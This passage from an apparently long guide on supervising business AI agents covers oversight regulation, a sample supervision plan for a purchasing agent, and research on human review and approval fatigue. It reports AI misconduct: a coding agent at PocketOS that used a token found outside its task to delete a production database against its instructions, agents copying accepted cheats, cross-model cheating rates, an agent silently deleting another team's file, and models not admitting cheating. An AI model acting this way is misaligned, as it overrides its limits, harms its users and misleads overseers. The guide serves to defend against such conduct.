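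### Official guidance for deployers

Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, and IMDA's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. It recommends limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and preparing users for their responsibilities. The framework is more useful to the distributor than the AI Act's high-risk rules because it covers ordinary business agents.

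Guidance from financial supervisors carries more weight, even where it is not law. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, including their use of AI agents. Breaking the authority's guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can consider how well a firm has followed them when assessing its risk.

In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, suggests in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider how to monitor an AI agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's binding Rule 3110 requires brokers to have a supervisory system with written procedures, whatever technology they use. A broker that lets an agent deal with clients without covering it in those procedures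 could therefore break that rule.

Deployers can also use voluntary standards to decide what to ask their suppliers. The AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems. Microsoft's internal standard, as Perez describes it, requires its developers to document how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. A deployer could ask any supplier for the same information and make the answer binding by writing it into the contract.

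### Responsibility without control

Critics object that oversight duties can make a person take the blame for a system they cannot control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the distributor names a personnel officer as overseer of its recruitment agent. She sees only the agent's summaries, cannot cut off its access and works for a manager who wants the vacancies filled quickly. If the agent rejects applicants unlawfully, she may look responsible because she is the named overseer.

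Perez raises a similar problem for whole organisations, where a deployer may have a duty to suspend an agent without the information to know when or the means to halt parts that other companies run. He compares deployers with airlines, which don't build their aircraft but can challenge the manufacturer because they employ engineers and analyse flight data themselves. Deployers cannot inspect a model in the same way.

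Article 26 puts the duty on the deployer and requires it to give overseers real authority. If the distributor names the personnel officer as overseer but gives her no power to intervene, it is in breach. Perez also acknowledges that deployers usually control the agent's connections to tools, so the distributor could cut off the recruitment agent's email without the model provider's help.

This reply is convincing for high-risk agents once the duties apply, though authority alone won't help an overseer who cannot see what the agent is doing. It is much less convincing for the purchasing agent, because Article 26 does not require the distributor to give that agent's overseer any authority. The objection is a good reason not to appoint overseers in name only, but a weaker argument against the duties themselves. Without those duties, providers would not have to build in a way to stop the agent,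 and deployers would not have to give anyone the authority to use it.

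## Writing the supervision plan

A deployer can use a supervision plan to give someone the authority to stop an agent, without waiting for a law. For a single business agent, the plan fits on one page. The order of the work matters because the entries depend on each other. The deployer can't decide which actions need approval until it has listed them, and the list depends on the credentials the agent can use.

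### Agents, owners and identities

The plan starts with a list of the agents in use. Managers may not know about all of them, because some come built into software the company already pays for, and employees run coding agents on their own laptops. The company is more likely to find them by checking invoices from AI providers, the applications that staff have connected to company email, and the keys issued for the ordering and payment systems. Sub-agents are listed under their orchestrator, with a note of how many it may start.

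Each agent then gets a named owner. In the NewCore survey, having a named owner was associated with having a one-step shutdown. The owner needs the power to change the agent's permissions or retire it. A department can't fill this role because everyone in it can assume a colleague is watching. For the distributor, the purchasing manager is a better owner than the head of IT because she can tell whether an order makes sense. The plan should state what happens when the owner leaves. A safe default is to end the agent's access that day unless someone else has become its owner.

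The plan next covers the agent's own identity and credentials, which the agent should not be able to pass on to another agent. The credentials need an expiry date because agents often keep running after the session in which someone authorised them. Without one, a login that a buyer set up for an afternoon's price comparison may still work a year later.

### Listing and sorting the actions

The plan needs to list both the actions the agent's job involves and everything its credentials would let it do. The second list is usually longer. For example, a login that can place orders may also be able to change delivery addresses, add suppliers or delete the order history.

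Any key in a file that the agent can open belongs on the second list too, even if nobody meant the agent to have it. The deployer should then remove whatever is on the second list but not the first. If the ordering system has no setting for this, the distributor can put a small program in front of it that passes on only permitted requests.

Three properties decide how much freedom the agent gets with the actions that remain:

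- **Reversibility** is whether the organisation can undo the action by itself, and for how long. An order that the distributor can cancel in its own system for an hour is reversible for that hour. After that, it needs the supplier's consent.
- **Value** is the most that one action can cost. The purchasing agent's average order is $500, but without a limit, one misplaced digit could make it $5,000.
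- **Reach** is how many systems and people the action affects. Changing the level at which the agent reorders a product costs nothing in itself, but it alters every later order for that product.

The level of control over an action should depend on whichever is worst of its cost, how hard it is to undo, and whom it reaches. A message to a supplier is free to send, but the distributor can't take it back and it reaches someone outside the company, so a message that promises future business needs more control than its cost alone would justify.

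The plan then specifies whether the agent takes each action alone, acts and reports to the supervisor, or waits at an approval gate. IMDA's framework suggests gates for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to reserve for approval. A spending limit would miss some unusual behaviour, such as an order of ordinary size for a product the distributor has never bought.

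Gates use up people's attention, so an organisation can't put one on every action. If every order had a gate, the distributor's buyer would have to review one every five minutes, and few people keep reading closely at that rate. Gating only orders above $1,000 would leave 18 a day to review.

### Supervisor, records and triggers

The supervisor watches the agent from day to day, and a deputy covers absences. In a small company, the owner may also be the supervisor. Both need a working login for the stop procedure and should have used it at least once. If neither is on duty, the agent shouldn't place orders.

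The log should record each request the agent made, its details, the response and who approved it, and it should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their conduct after tests in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

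A trigger should be a number or an event that software can detect. "Unusual activity" is too vague, because two supervisors would disagree about what counts and a tired one would let it pass. Each trigger should lead to either an alert to the supervisor or an automatic pause. The plan also needs a date for its next review and a list of changes that bring the review forward.

The table shows a complete plan for the purchasing agent. The names and figures are invented.

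| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and purpose | Purchasing agent; reorders stock from approved suppliers |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, purchasing manager; access ends the day she leaves unless the managing director has named a successor |
| Supervisor and deputy | Piotr Lis, senior buyer; deputy Joan Pike, buyer |
| Running hours | 8 am to 6 pm on working days, with one of the two on duty |
| Identity | Own login for the stock system, the ordering system and one mailbox; expires every 30 days; no access to staff files or other logins |
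| Model | Gemini 4 Neon, version fixed in the contract with the software supplier |
| Sub-agents | Up to five, for collecting quotes only |
| Acts alone | Reads stock levels; compares prices |
| Acts and reports | Asks for quotes; orders up to $1,000 of products bought in the past year; supervisor gets an hourly list |
| Waits for approval | Orders from $1,000 to $5,000; first order of any product; cancellations; any promise about future purchases |
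| Blocked in the systems | Orders above $5,000; paying invoices; adding suppliers; changing delivery or bank details; deleting records |
| Limits set in the ordering system | 30 orders an hour; $80,000 a day |
| Records | Every request, reply and approval, kept for two years; every order and promise also goes in the commitment register |
| Alerts the supervisor | More than 20 orders in an hour; a price 15% above the last one paid; the same order twice in a day |
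| Pauses the agent | Hourly or daily limit reached; any attempt at a blocked action; a supplier confirms an order that nobody can trace |
| Who may stop it | Owner, supervisor, deputy or the IT technician on duty, without asking anyone |
| Review | Every three months; after any pause; before any change of model, tools, credentials or owner |

An organisation should work out the most damage an agent could do in an hour under its plan. Under this plan, the agent could place 30 orders of $1,000 each without approval, spending $30,000 before the hourly limit paused it. If the distributor couldn't absorb that cost, it should lower the limits now. Reading the log more often would help less, since a faulty agent could reach the hourly limit within minutes.

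### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its staging environment. Staging is a test copy of the system, kept separate from production, the live version that customers use.

Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The agent used it to send a single request, which deleted the production database and the backups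 in the same volume within nine seconds.

Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had a record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but were still being billed, because the payment company held their details separately.

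More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell the customer whether it could recover his data. It had recovered the data by 27 April, when he announced this, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

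When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. He presents this as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about the details, since some of them come from the chatbot. That caution is sensible because a model's explanation of its own action may be no more than plausible text. The important facts don't depend on the agent's explanation, since Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion.

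Crane complains that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, says customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. They may both be partly right, because the limits he describes concern where a token works, and he mentions no way to restrict an ordinary token to one kind of operation. If there is none, even the most narrowly limited token for managing production domains could have deleted production storage, and PocketOS would have had to keep the token out of the agent's reach.

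A supervision plan could have interrupted this sequence at several points.

| What happened | Line in the plan | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a fix | Blocked actions | The choice would have had no effect without a credential that could delete |
| It searched other files and found a token | Identity | The agent could open only its task's files and use only its own credentials |
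| A token for web domains could delete production data | List of what each credential permits | Someone would have checked the token's powers before storing it, then narrowed or removed it |
| Railway carried out the request at once | Reversibility | A trial on a spare volume would have shown that this route had no undo |
| The backups went with the database | Reversibility | A daily copy held elsewhere, out of the agent's reach, would have limited the loss to a day |
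| Recovery depended on Railway and took days | Recovery contact and tested restore | PocketOS could have restored its own recent copy that evening |

The second and third lines matter most because either could have prevented the deletion, while the last two would only have limited the damage. According to Crane, PocketOS's project instructions and Cursor's own instructions both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked, but these were text in the prompt and nothing enforced them.

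The reversibility entries need regular testing because a provider's undo may not cover every route. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours when its API, the interface other software uses, still carried them out immediately. Abdelwahab reports that the API now has the same delay. But in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, Subham asked Railway to restore a project, and support staff replied that deletions through the API or command line were immediate and permanent. That reply may predate the change or describe a route the change missed. A customer can check in a few minutes by deleting a test project.

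The rescue may not be repeatable either. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same help. The customer was told that PocketOS's case was very different because the agent there had deleted the whole volume through Railway's own system. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends exporting the data separately.

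Other users have reported incidents like the one at PocketOS. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 622 involve destructive actions and 49 involve misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified these complaints, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to post when an agent causes damage than when it works normally. We therefore can't use the counts to estimate how often agents take destructive actions, but they suggest that organisations should plan for them.

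### Actions that no stop can reach

The PocketOS deletion also shows where a plan can't rely on the off-switch. Suppose a faulty agent repeats an action *r* times a minute, each time causing a loss of *v*, and people need *T* minutes to notice and halt it. The total loss is roughly *v* × *r* × *T*, but never less than *v*, because nobody can detect a wrong action before it starts.

For the distributor's faulty agent, *v* is $500 and *r* is 10. If *T* is 20 minutes, the loss is about $100,000, and cutting *T* to two minutes reduces it to $10,000. At PocketOS, there was only one action, and *v* was the whole database. Even a supervisor who was watching the screen and ready to stop the agent would have lost the data, because they would have seen the request only as it went out.

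Before the agent starts work, the organisation therefore has to block any action that finishes faster than a person can respond, or make it wait for approval. Permissions limit the damage from a single mistake, and the stop limits the number of mistakes. If taking an action once would cause more harm than the organisation can bear, the plan should block it or require approval, however reliable the agent has been.

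The deployer has to apply the limit at the resource it wants to protect. A limit on the agent's own tools could have missed the agent's direct call to Railway in the PocketOS case, but if the token had lacked permission to delete volumes, the deletion would have failed however the agent used the token.

A provider can also hold every deletion for, say, 48 hours, which gives people who receive an alert two days to cancel an action that would otherwise take seconds. This is a good second line of defence, but only the provider can set it up.

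The most dangerous permissions tend to be those a business rarely uses, so an agent can lose them and remain useful. PocketOS had no routine need to delete its production database, and the distributor seldom needs to change a supplier's bank details. A person can do these things by hand with very little extra work. Withholding many other permissions does make an agent less useful. For example, a coding agent that can't touch production needs a person to release its work.

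### Widening autonomy in stages

Blocked actions can stay blocked indefinitely. For gated actions, it is sensible for the deployer to start with close supervision and relax the approval requirements only when the agent's recorded performance supports it.

The distributor might use three stages. In the first, the agent proposes all 120 daily orders and a buyer approves, changes or rejects each one. In the second, which the plan above describes, the agent places small repeat orders without approval. In the third, the approval threshold rises to $2,000 for suppliers with a clean record. The plan should state what evidence is needed to move the agent up a stage and what would move it back down. One order that nobody can explain might be enough to move it back.

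The record has to be based on the agent's proposals rather than the distributor's final purchases. If the buyer corrects four proposals a day, the purchases will look perfect because of those corrections, and the agent will wrongly seem ready for more freedom.

A short run of good results is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent gets a share *p* of its orders wrong, the chance of *n* correct orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

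Of the distributor's 120 daily orders, 102 are for $1,000 or less. If the agent handles 50 of these without an error, which takes about half a day, its error rate could still be almost 6%, or six bad orders a day. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, it needs to handle about 3,000 orders without an error. That takes around 30 working days for the small orders and 167, or about eight months, for the 18 larger ones. The distributor can therefore reasonably give the agent autonomy over small orders long before large ones.

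Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that errors are independent and that future orders will resemble past ones. One wrong stock figure can cause a series of bad orders, and a month of routine purchases may contain none of the odd requests that cause an agent to make mistakes. The distributor should deliberately add such requests during the first stage, for example a discontinued product, a price quoted per box instead of per item, and an email that asks the agent to send orders to a new address.

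Testing an agent alone can also give misleading results if it will work with other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which meant cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated.

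The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These tasks had automated checks, and collecting quotes may offer fewer chances to cheat. Still, if the distributor requires three quotes for each product and one sub-agent finds that an invented quote passes the check, Vaid's results suggest that others with access to the same record could copy it. The distributor should therefore test the sub-agents together before giving them more freedom. After an incident, clearing the shared record may not be enough, and it would be safer to start new sub-agents that have never seen the cheat.

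### When the model changes

A performance record describes one model working with one set of tools. If the software supplier replaces the model, the permissions stay the same, but much of the evidence for them no longer applies.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its model. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a case similar to PocketOS. When asked to free up space in a shared store, an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

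| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The distributor's plan names Gemini 4 Neon. If the supplier switched the agent to Gemini 3.8 Flash, its cheating rate on this test would be almost eight times as high, even though the developer, product and permissions would stay the same. A model change can also be an improvement, as with Anthropic's move from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

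Small differences in the table mean little. Faisal reports that the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be clearly better than Neon. He also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against instructions hidden in the text an agent reads, which matters for an agent that opens suppliers' emails.

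Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. AISI ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluator METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of coding tasks. These rates are good evidence that one model's record can't be assumed to hold for another, though they don't predict how many purchase orders will go wrong.

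The distributor should therefore review the plan whenever the agent's model changes. The safest response is to return the agent to the first stage and build a new record, which for small orders means another 30 working days of approvals. The distributor can shorten this period by giving the new model last month's stock levels and prices and comparing its proposed orders with those the buyers approved. This replay covers thousands of orders quickly and puts no money at risk. But it sends no emails to suppliers, so it can't show how the new model would handle their replies, and the emails still need a period of live supervision.

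## Making human review catch errors

Under the purchasing agent's supervision plan, 18 orders a day wait for a buyer's approval, but this prevents a bad order only if the buyer notices the problem. In recent experiments with AI agents, people missed most of the errors that nothing else had flagged, and many felt confident the work was correct. A deployer therefore needs to choose carefully what people review and test how many errors they catch.

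### Four forms of review

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it (often called "human in the loop"), watch the agent live with the power to step in (often called "human on the loop"), or check a sample of its work afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who sets the agent's objectives and reviews its overall results. Another AI can also check every action and either block the doubtful ones or pass them to a person.

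| Form of review | What it costs the distributor | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Three minutes an order, while the agent waits | Errors that don't show on the approval screen, and those a buyer approves out of habit |
| Live monitoring | A buyer's attention for up to ten hours a day | Actions that finish before anyone can react |
| Sampling afterwards | 30 minutes a day for ten orders | Most one-off errors; the rest come to light too late to prevent |
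| Checks by another AI | Fees, set-up and time spent on false alarms | Errors that depend on facts it can't see, such as a phone call with a supplier |

Reviewers can only catch errors in what they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one action. If a buyer approves "restock printer paper", nothing on the screen shows that the agent will enter 100 pallets instead of 100 boxes.

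With live monitoring, people often intervene too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which agents went wrong. In many of those involving more autonomous agents, users regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. Live monitoring works better for faults that build up, such as a run of duplicate orders.

Sampling also works best on repeated faults. Suppose a buyer checks ten of the day's 102 smaller orders at random. If only one order is wrong, the sample has about a 10% chance of including it. If an outdated price list has caused errors in 20 orders, the chance of including at least one of them is 90%.

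In practice, people combine these forms. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same technology company. The developers set limits and worked out a plan with the agent before it started, monitored it live, and reviewed the results. Some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

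### The workload for the purchasing agent

If the buyer spends three minutes on each order, she needs six hours a day to review all 120 orders, or 54 minutes to review only the 18 above $1,000. If the agent gets 2% of its orders wrong, whatever their size, it makes 2.4 wrong orders a day. If the buyer catches 70% of the wrong orders she reviews, reviewing every order leaves 2.4 × 0.3, or about 0.7, uncaught each day. Reviewing only the orders above $1,000 catches 18 × 0.02 × 0.7, or about 0.25, and leaves about 2.1.

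Reviewing every order catches 1.4 more wrong orders a day than reviewing only the larger ones, but takes five more hours. That is about 3.6 hours for each extra error, or $107 if a buyer's time costs $30 an hour. If suppliers take back unopened boxes for a $50 fee, reviewing only the larger orders is cheaper. If the distributor has to keep whatever it orders, a wrong small order could cost several hundred dollars, and full review would probably save money.

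This calculation assumes that the buyer is as careful with the 120th order as with the first. If the longer day reduced her detection rate to 40%, full review would still leave fewer wrong orders in total than threshold review, about 1.4 a day. But it would miss twice as many wrong orders above $1,000, because she would be less likely to catch errors in those orders too. Below a detection rate of 10.5%, full review would leave more wrong orders in total.

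Threshold review is therefore the better choice when small errors are easy to reverse and large ones are not, provided the distributor has evidence for the 2% error rate. The distributor could also use half an hour of the time saved each day to check a sample of small orders and see whether that rate is rising.

### How often reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Approval fatigue occurs when people who face many requests stop reading them closely.

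Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of approval fatigue in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or rejected an agent's commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 13.6% rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

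That 5% is below the 10.5% at which full review becomes worse than threshold review for the distributor. The comparison is rough, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the outcome than a buyer would. A buyer who spends three minutes on each order should also do better than someone clicking through prompts. But if she starts approving each order in a few seconds, the distributor can no longer assume more review means fewer errors.

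Auto mode, an automated check that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. This suggests that a person who approves actions after an AI check adds little unless they have information the check lacks.

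Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and this comparison doesn't show how often the check blocks safe commands. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He also stresses that the check missed 11% of dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

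An organisation can use an AI to help a person judge, instead of letting it decide for them, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that giving meaningful help is difficult. It reports two studies in which people judged answers with access to an AI that they knew was usually right.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. About 62% of users have turned the requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 2% of the purchasing agent's orders are wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98%.

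Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of supervision. In the earlier usage data from Anthropic, experienced users interrupted more often, but only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The data also showed some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

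Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied reviewers who had no time limit. Each of the 36 participants had at least basic Python skills and used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

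The time people spent on a task was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had dealt with the hidden defect. They took an average of 10.8 minutes when they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on fixing it. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the distributor, this suggests choosing a reviewer who knows the stock and the suppliers over one who is good with AI tools.

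Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Immediately after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, an agent with a 2% error rate makes one mistake in every 50 orders on average, so its reviewer has plenty of time to become less careful between mistakes.

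### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that this damage lasts longer than tiredness, which passes after a break. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. A buyer who has spent two years only approving an agent's orders may no longer know what a normal price looks like.

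Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewer fatigue could make the agents worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions to their output, and tired reviewers tend to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. If developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour summaries that are easy to skim, which would make errors even harder to notice.

They answer three objections:

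- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Their reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these help, but people need skill and attention to use them, and no screen design cures a reviewer's exhaustion.
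- **Better-aligned models, which reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary.** They respond that nobody has demonstrated this. Training on human approvals could also teach a model to exploit reviewers' weaknesses.

The evidence for their argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment provides evidence of a decline within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from people's own reports and from studies of other uses of AI and automation, including one of brain activity during essay writing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

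Their reply about alignment is also compatible with a more modest option, in which automated checks take over routine approvals and people keep the decisions that need judgement. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement. On current evidence, this option seems a better use of people than asking them to approve everything.

### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

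Poor reviewers are a bigger problem when a rule treats their presence as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, limit fully automated decisions, while others, such as Canada's directive on automated decision-making, emphasise human discretion.

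Green found two flaws in policies that require human oversight of the algorithms agencies use. People are generally unable to provide the required oversight, and the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

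In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider the evidence mixed, because operators did find the system's errors in some studies. They argue that oversight can work if the person has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A buyer who can reject orders and see past prices would still not meet all four conditions if she were too exhausted to concentrate, or if her bonus depended on approving orders quickly.

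*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a later reply by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), describes oversight as work that an organisation deliberately assigns, often to several people rather than a single reviewer. Some correct individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over weeks, and others enforce legal and contractual duties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

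Neither reply removes the need for the evidence Green asks for, because a reviewer can meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still miss most errors. The distributor should find out how many errors its buyers catch before it relies on their review, although it doesn't need a public vote to buy stock.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

**Seeded test errors** directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing. The distributor could add one false order a day to the approval queue, such as a duplicate or an order with the wrong unit or an old price. The ordering system would have to refuse these orders even if the buyer approved them.

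After 20 working days, a buyer who had caught 14 of the 20 seeded errors would have a measured rate of 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 48% to 85%. That is precise enough to distinguish her from someone approving out of habit. The rate may be slightly higher than it would be in normal work, because the seeded errors would outnumber the real ones in her queue by almost three to one and keep her more alert.

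Telling reviewers what they missed may also help them improve. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, so the distributor should keep the scores out of pay reviews.

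**Plan previews** have some experimental support. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people weren't correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they appeared. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully, though a plan may also give them more to disagree with.

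A convincing plan can give reviewers false confidence. According to *Waypoint* (2026), developers sometimes assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they spent less effort reviewing the code. Each morning, the distributor's agent could list the products, quantities and suppliers for that day's orders, and the buyer could edit and approve the list. Software would then hold any order that differed from it.

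The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test indirectly supports using **fewer, better-chosen approval gates**. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending people too many decisions can reduce safety. It also warns that an attacker could flood a reviewer with requests. Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The distributor could limit the number of requests per hour and pause the agent when it exceeds the limit.

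**Readable logs** save time, but the evidence that they help people catch more errors is weak. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In one task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster. Their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

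Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention, so longer explanations wouldn't solve the problem either. The distributor would do better to show reviewers one line per order, with the quantity, the price, the last price paid and any assumption the agent made. The quantities and prices should come from the ordering system, because the agent may report them incorrectly.

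The case for **rotation** rests mainly on argument and on research into older automation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it along with enforced breaks and regular practice without AI, but neither Anthropic nor Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether rotation helps people who review agents. The distributor could easily try it by having two buyers split the 18 daily approvals and each place a few orders by hand every week. Each buyer would review nine orders a day, far fewer than the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers did worst.

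## Recording and limiting the commitments agents make

The distributor owes a supplier money once the purchasing agent sends an order, whether a buyer approved it or it was one of the 102 smaller orders a day that nobody reviews in advance. Promises the agent makes by email may also leave the distributor owing money. The law usually treats all of these as the organisation's own commitments, so the distributor has to limit what the agent can promise before a message goes out and keep a reliable list of what it has promised.

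### Explicit and implied commitments

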